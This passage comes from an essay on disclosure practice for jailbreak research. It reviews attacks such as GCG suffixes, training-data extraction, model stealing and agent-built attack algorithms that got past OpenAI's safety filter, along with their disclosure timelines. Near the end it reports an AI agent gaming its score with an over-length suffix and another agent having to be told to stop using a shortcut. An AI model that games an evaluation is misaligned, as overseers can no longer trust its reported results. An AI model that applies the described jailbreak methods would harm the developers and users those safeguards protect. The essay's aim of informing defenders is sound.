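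The severity of a jailbreak depends on the model. The same attack might be harmless on a small model with little capability in biology and serious on one that could guide someone through making a pathogen. In the second case the worst outcome could be a pandemic, as with H5N1, so a researcher has good reason to be as careful as the NSABB wanted to be in 2011. Most published attacks are far less dangerous. A rule that treated every gradient attack like H5N1 would give AI researchers the problem that tuberculosis researchers have now.

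Authority over publication was divided in 2012 too. The NSABB could only advise, *Science* and *Nature* decided what to print, and the Dutch government then insisted that its permission was also needed. No advisory board has an official role in the publication of AI attacks. A developer's terms don't bind someone who works only on another company's downloaded model. The US government influences biology mainly through research funding, which would give it less influence here because a gradient attack on a small open-weight model needs no special laboratory and often no grant.

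## How much of an attack should be published, and when?

Researchers who attack AI models have made very different choices about publication. Some gave developers 90 days' notice and then published nearly everything. Others told nobody in advance, and one well-known jailbreaker said he was keeping an attack to himself. The attack text is usually the part most worth withholding, because anybody can use it and only a few people need it to build a defence. Methods are harder to judge because other researchers need them to test defences, but AI agents can now combine published methods into stronger ones.

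### What happened to six attacks

Zou and colleagues shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing GCG, the gradient attack that adds a computed suffix to a request. They released the method and code in July 2023, arguing that the technique was easy to implement, that it resembled earlier ones, and that any determined team would have thought of it. *Wired* reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had blocked the suffixes in the paper but didn't know how to block such attacks in general. A 90-day embargo probably wouldn't have given them enough time to find a general defense. Leading closed models now resist most such suffixes, but that took years of further work on training and filters.

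Nasr, Carlini and colleagues followed the software custom more closely with the attack in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), which got ChatGPT to reproduce its training data. They found the flaw on 11 July 2023, told OpenAI on 30 August, and published 90 days later. They also shared their findings with the makers of the open-weight models in the study. In a blog post, they distinguished between patching an exploit and fixing a vulnerability. OpenAI could block the unusual prompt that triggered the behaviour, but the model would still have memorised the data. In December, 404 Media reported that ChatGPT had begun to treat the prompt as a possible breach of its rules.

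*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) described a flaw that was easier to fix. Some companies' interfaces gave customers detailed information about the probabilities of a model's next words, which the researchers used to calculate the model's last layer. This cost less than $20 for two small OpenAI models. The researchers got OpenAI's approval before extracting the parameters, told every service they knew to be vulnerable, and later deleted the data. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. This case is the most like a software disclosure of the six, because the companies could restrict a feature without retraining anything.

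*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) describes attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 in which another model wrote the prompts and revised them over up to ten turns. Four of the 15 conversations ended in a jailbreak. Owiredu-Ashley notified none of the three companies, reasoning that the framings were already widely known and the study had found no new technical vulnerability. That is a good reason to publish the method but a weaker one for not telling the companies, because each jailbreak was also a new finding about a product, and a company could have tried the exact prompts on its current filters. However, Owiredu-Ashley ran only one conversation for each pairing of model and task, so the companies would have had to repeat the attacks to learn much.

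*Claudini* (2026), a study in which AI agents designed new attack algorithms, came with all the algorithms and the code for testing them. Its main text does not mention giving advance notice to the developers of the open-weight models it covers.

In June 2026, SecurityWeek reported that a jailbreaker who calls himself Pliny the Liberator claimed to have bypassed Claude Fable 5's safeguards shortly after its release. In July he said he was withholding a universal jailbreak. It is unclear which developers, if any, he told, or whether any of them changed a safeguard. Keeping an attack from the public does little for a developer that hasn't seen it either, because the developer has no examples to train a filter on. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would like Anthropic to accept chemical, biological and other jailbreaks on the same open terms as cyber ones.

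| Attack | Who heard first | Delay | What the researcher withheld | What developers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG (2023) | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic | No fixed period | Little; method and code public | Blocked the published suffixes |
| Training-data extraction (2023) | OpenAI; makers of the open-weight models studied | 90 days | Some personal details in the extracted text | OpenAI restricted the prompt |
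| Partial model stealing (2024) | OpenAI, Google and other services | Until OpenAI and Google had added defences | A measurement of GPT-3.5 Turbo's size | Restricted their interfaces |
| Owiredu-Ashley (2026) | Nobody | None | Successful prompts; two of the five tasks | None reported |
| *Claudini* (March 2026) | No notice mentioned | None mentioned | Nothing | None reported |
| Pliny's universal jailbreak (July 2026) | Unclear | No date given | The whole attack | Unclear |

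### Does publication help attackers or defenders more?

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe offered a way to decide how much to publish, and when, in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). Many AI researchers had borrowed their views on openness from software security, where publishing a flaw often helps defenders more than attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe argued against assuming the same of AI research.

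In their framework, publication helps attackers more if they wouldn't otherwise have got the knowledge and can use it. It helps defenders more if it gets more people looking for a solution, if a good solution exists, and if that solution can reach everyone who needs it. Ordinary software does well on the last two conditions because a vendor can usually write a patch and distribute it cheaply. No comparable fix exists for people's readiness to believe convincing fake text, a common worry about language models at the time.

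The conditions give different answers for a method, an attack text and a product finding.

| Condition | Attack method | Attack text | Product finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get it anyway? | Often, if it resembles published methods | Only if they can produce a similar one | Often, by trying the product |
| Can they use it? | With enough skill and computing power, or a capable AI agent | Yes, by pasting it | Only if they also have an attack |
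| Does publication bring in defenders? | Yes, researchers and other developers | Few, since the developer can get the text privately | Yes, customers and companies that build on the model |
| Is there a solution? | A partial one, such as a retrained filter | Usually a block | Often, for a closed model |
| Can the solution reach everyone? | Not people running released copies | Not people running released copies | Customers can switch models or add a filter |

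Of the parts of an attack that could be published, the exact text has the worst balance of harm and benefit. In a hypothetical case, suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a model, 50 of them could build a working jailbreak from a published method, and 800 could paste in a finished one. Publishing the text along with the method would give another 750 people a usable attack. The developer would gain nothing from publication that it wouldn't get from a private report.

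Researchers should usually publish a product finding soon after any quick fix, because customers need it to decide whether to add their own protection. The finding may help an attacker choose a target, as a leaderboard of weak safeguards does, but it doesn't show an attacker how to break the model. How much to publish and when varies most for methods, because somebody else would find a small improvement on GCG much sooner than an entirely new kind of attack.

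The lack of a fix for released copies of an open-weight model doesn't by itself justify keeping an attack secret. Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, discuss a hypothetical case that Kohno and colleagues devised for debates on security ethics. Researchers find a flaw in a medical implant that nobody can repair because its manufacturer has gone out of business. Publishing would respect the patients' right to know, but it would also make them afraid of something they can do nothing about. Kohno and colleagues show that established moral theories can justify either choice. The argument for telling a company that uses an open-weight model is stronger than the argument for telling the patients, because the company can add a filter or change models.

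Shevlane and Dafoe considered only misuse, so their framework leaves out other benefits of publication, such as letting scientists correct each other. It also doesn't provide the numbers needed to weigh one condition against another. It is most useful for showing when the reason given for a decision doesn't support it. For example, "the techniques were already known" is relevant to whether attackers would have got the method anyway, but not to whether a company needs to be told about an attack on its own product.

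### GPT-2 and release in stages

The best-known staged release in AI was of a language model, OpenAI's GPT-2. In February 2019, OpenAI announced the model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full one to write misleading news, impersonate others or produce spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model on 5 November.

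OpenAI used the nine months to gather evidence, partly by giving outside institutions early access. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the version released in August scored 6.72, which suggested that releasing the full model would add little danger. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time, but didn't consider it accurate enough to use alone. It reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse by November.

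Two recent graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had meanwhile rebuilt the full model using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, and they published their version in August. The delay therefore prevented anyone from downloading a comparable model for about six months.

It is hard to know whether the delay prevented any harm. The absence of visible misuse could mean that caution worked, that GPT-2 was never very dangerous, or that nobody noticed the misuse. Each release did produce evidence for the next decision, which is the more useful lesson. Gokaslan and Cohen's work also showed that a capable outsider can reproduce a model from a detailed paper, even if the original researchers withhold the model itself.

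A research group can release an attack in stages too. It could announce that a safeguard fails and how badly, then describe the method, then release the code, and publish the attack texts last or never. As with GPT-2, the stages only add delay unless the group learns something between them. It could check whether the developer's new filter stops fresh examples, or whether somebody else has published a similar method. Even the first announcement may reveal too much if the attack is simple, since an AI agent found an OCaml flaw from a rough idea of what the flaw involved.

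Private stages also begin earlier than researchers may expect. Lent and colleagues discuss another hypothetical case, in which a software company's employee reviews an anonymous paper and finds that it describes a severe flaw in the company's product. Warning the company would protect its users but break the authors' confidence. The authors could have avoided the problem by telling the company before they submitted the paper. The same applies to attacks on AI models, because many people who review such papers work for AI developers. A researcher who wants an embargo should start it before submission, when it may not delay publication, since peer review often takes months.

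### Publishing the method without the prompts

Owiredu-Ashley's study adopts a common compromise, though one that can fall short. It describes the general framing strategies that worked but leaves out the successful prompts. Owiredu-Ashley reasons that the exact wording could help attackers without adding much to the research, and offers the full material to researchers who ask for it.

However, the study lists the attacking model among the materials it releases. In early tests, GPT-4 had refused about 85% of requests to write attacks, so Owiredu-Ashley fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on more than 10,000 examples to write them. Someone with that model and enough hardware can generate new prompts for the same tasks. Withholding the original prompts still stops people who can only copy and paste them, but it does much less to stop anyone who can run the model.

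Whether to withhold prompts should depend on how hard they are to regenerate from the rest of the release. GCG's public code was enough to produce new suffixes, so removing a few examples from the paper would have achieved little after the first days. A handwritten jailbreak may be harder to reconstruct if its success depended on particular wording. Before publishing, the researcher could give the draft to a colleague or an AI agent that hasn't seen the prompts and see how long it takes them to produce a working one. If it takes only an afternoon, withholding the prompts achieves little. Even if the paper omits the prompts, developers should get the complete set privately so that they can train filters on them.

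### The MLCommons rules

In October, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) set out a more elaborate approach in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. MLCommons is a consortium of companies and universities that develops standard tests for AI. Its researchers sent 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm, to eight open-weight models, then altered the requests with known jailbreak techniques and sent them again. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.1% to 18.7%.

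Maple and colleagues publish each model's overall grade and how far its safety fell under attack. They also publish average results for each kind of harm and attack, the rules for judging answers, and the measured error rates of those judgments. They withhold the identities of the individual attacks, the altered prompts, the code, and parts of the automated judge. Authorised auditors and trusted researchers can see the evidence under controlled conditions.

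The rules give two reasons for secrecy: publishing prompts, templates and code would make misuse easier, and developers could train their models to pass the published test without making them safer in general. The second reason is more persuasive here, because MLCommons took all its attacks from existing research, practitioners' reports and community submissions. A determined attacker could find many of them elsewhere, but a developer wouldn't know which ones the test included.

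MLCommons treats every release as irreversible and judges each item by its worst realistic harm rather than its typical harm. It considers how severe, widespread and reversible the harm would be, whether the information has a lawful use, and whether attackers are held back more by a lack of information or a lack of materials. For weapons that could kill large numbers of people, it expects never to publish anything more specific than an average across models.

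Child-safety experts told MLCommons that publishing each model's results on child sexual exploitation would help organisations that respond to such abuse, so MLCommons expects to publish them in future, even though saying as little as possible might seem the obvious choice on this subject. This supports treating findings about a product separately from the text of an attack, because an organisation can use the fact that a particular model is weak without seeing the prompts.

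Maple and colleagues held back each model's results on each kind of harm, and the immediate reason was accuracy. They decided to publish figures this sensitive only with margins of error, and their automated judge made too many mistakes for that. This is a sensible rule for product findings generally, because a false report that a model helps people make weapons could mislead customers and draw attackers to the model, and nobody can fully retract such a report.

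The secrecy makes the results harder for outside researchers to interpret. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues suggest that these models might be robust, might not have understood the altered requests, or might have refused because the prompts looked like jailbreaks. The judge may also have made errors. An outside researcher would need the prompts and answers to tell which explanation is right.

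Controlled access should solve that problem, but Maple and colleagues mention only one review of the attack code so far, by a member organisation. Maple's co-authors include employees of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and NVIDIA, which all release open-weight models. This makes review by people outside the consortium more important, though it doesn't mean anyone influenced the results. MLCommons would be more convincing if it published who may apply for access, how long a decision takes and how many applications it rejects. The tiered system for the DNA-screening data suggests that such a procedure is feasible.

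MLCommons gave nobody time to repair the models before publishing the results. It circulated preliminary results to its working group and outside experts, and its policy let the provider of an open-weight model decline publication only if the licence prohibited benchmarking. None did. A long embargo would have had little purpose, since the providers couldn't have repaired copies already released. A few days' notice to large hosts would have been more useful, at least for the models that did worst.

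### The case for openness

Defenders often need an attack's code as well as its description. A large developer can rebuild an attack from a paper, but a university group or a small company that hosts open-weight models may not have the staff to do so. Lent and colleagues point out that most researchers in this field have fewer resources than malicious attackers, and can help each other by sharing code. If only the largest developers receive the details, the least protected models may be the last to improve.

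Keeping attacks secret can also make a poor defence look good. People who propose a new defence tend to test it on attacks that are easy to obtain, usually with their default settings, whereas a real attacker would study the defence and adapt. *Claudini* includes tests on Meta-SecAlign-70B, an open-weight model trained to resist prompt injection. The best existing method succeeded 82% of the time, even after automated tuning, while the best new ones succeeded every time. Customers are better off learning that a defence can be beaten from researchers than from criminals, and other researchers can't confirm the result without the attack code.

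Public code also lets people correct exaggerated claims about attacks. Meade and colleagues could build new GCG suffixes because Zou and colleagues had published their method, and they found that the suffixes often failed to transfer. Without that check, developers and governments might have thought that one suffix would probably jailbreak almost any model. Replication matters especially in jailbreak research, where a lenient automated judge can count failed attacks as successes. If a researcher releases neither the prompts nor the answers, readers cannot check the judge's verdicts.

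The field is less open than these arguments suggest it should be. Lent and colleagues examined 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language software and found that 36% were effectively closed-source. They did not count a link to an empty repository as a release. The figure may not hold for jailbreak research as a whole, because the sample came from keyword searches of one large archive and included papers on defences. It also left out preprints such as the original GCG paper, though researchers publish many of their attacks as preprints.

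Closed code isn't evidence of careful disclosure either. The same survey found that responsible disclosure was not widely adopted. If a researcher publishes a method but neither releases the code nor tells the developer, skilled attackers may still write the code themselves, while the affected company gets no warning and less experienced defenders can't test their systems.

These arguments justify publishing methods and evaluation code by default, but they are less convincing for working prompts. JailbreakBench, an open benchmark, requires submitters to release their attack prompts, which makes results easy to check. But Maple and colleagues object that developers can train on public prompts and so raise their scores without making their models more robust. Researchers can check most claims using prompts they generate themselves, as Meade and colleagues did, and a trusted reviewer can check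 the rest.

In its discussion of risks, *Claudini* makes the broader claim that keeping vulnerabilities quiet only helps attackers who would have found them anyway. This is true of some attackers, but publishing the text of an attack also helps people who would never have found it, and a delay can keep it from them until a filter is ready. How many such people there are depends increasingly on what AI agents can do for them.

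### What agents make of published attacks

*Claudini* used AI agents to try to improve the algorithms that search for attack texts, rather than to write jailbreaks directly. Each agent started with a library of more than 30 published methods, the results of earlier tests, and a program that scored new methods under a fixed limit on computing. It studied the library, wrote and tested a new method, looked at the score and tried again, usually for about 100 rounds. Most of the experiments used Claude Opus 4.6.

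One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI that companies can use to filter requests and answers. On 40 harmful requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that the agents hadn't seen, the best existing method got 47.5% past the filter. Two separate runs with Opus 4.6 produced methods that got 75% and 80% past it. Getting past the filter doesn't mean that the model behind it would answer. But an attacker could develop a suffix on a private copy of the filter and then try it on a company's service, so a company that relies on this filter has good reason to want a warning.

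The agents used three smaller, unrelated models to develop the methods that later succeeded every time on Meta-SecAlign-70B. The task on those smaller models was to make them write random strings. The search algorithm carried over to the larger model, but no finished attack text did, and each attack still needed the target's own weights. The results therefore provide little evidence about direct attacks on closed models, whose weights outsiders don't have.

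The agents mostly combined parts of published methods and adjusted their settings, and they rarely came up with new ideas. To find out how much the library mattered, the researchers repeated the random-string task with agents that received only GCG. In this test, a lower score means the method came closer to forcing the required text.

| Starting material | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
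| Full library and earlier results | 0.12 | 1.06 |
| GCG only, with internet access | 2.12 | 6.03 |

For comparison, the best published method scored 3.78 with its original settings and 1.70 after automated tuning. Both agents did much worse without the library of published methods, so those methods help agents build stronger attacks. This is evidence against the claim that publishing another method adds no risk.

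Yet Opus 4.6 still beat the original version of the best published method, partly by searching the internet. It found another published method and downloaded a small model to use with it. GPT-5.5 mostly kept adjusting GCG's settings. The experiment therefore took away a convenient collection of methods, but the agents could still access published research.

It also removed more than 30 methods at once, while a researcher deciding what to publish today controls only one. Nobody can withdraw the methods already in the library. Publishing one more variation on them would probably help an agent very little, because the agent might arrive at something similar by itself. Withholding a new idea could make more difference, since the agents seldom produced any. A researcher should therefore consider delaying publication longer for a new kind of attack than for a better version of a known one, even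 if the better version has the higher success rate.

Rediscovery is also likely to be faster than it was when people did all the work. Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from Moonshot, independently arrived at the same central idea on the random-string task. In the tests on OpenAI's filter, the two runs with Opus produced very different algorithms that worked about equally well. An embargo on one wouldn't have prevented the other, so agents can shorten an embargo's useful life even without rediscovering the embargoed attack.

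Developers can't rely on closing attackers' accounts to slow this down, because attackers can run Kimi K2.6 on hardware they control. It did about as well as Opus 4.6 on new examples of the random-string task, and its best method also succeeded every time on Meta-SecAlign-70B. Attackers would still need considerable computing power and some supervision. After running out of real improvements, Opus 4.6 began to game its score, for example by using a longer suffix than the rules allowed, and the researchers had to tell GPT-5.5 to stop using a shortcut. But stronger agents have appeared since, and the researchers conclude that their results are a lower limit on what such agents can do.

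Agents also make withholding the prompts less useful when the method is published. If agents let 400 of the 1,000 people in the earlier example build a jailbreak from the published method, instead of 50, then withholding the prompts stops 400 people instead of 750. Stopping 400 people is still worthwhile if the model could help with something very dangerous, but it no longer justifies describing every step of the method in the same paper.

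An embargo can still give the developer of a closed model time to retrain a filter. Sangfor's updates and Anthropic's response to the Amazon report suggest that a delay of weeks will often be enough. In those weeks, the developer can also have agents search its own model for attacks, using access to the weights that outsiders lack, and then train the filter on whatever they find as well as on the reported attack. Keeping a variation on a known method secret for many months afterwards offers much less protection, because attackers' agents can keep searching.
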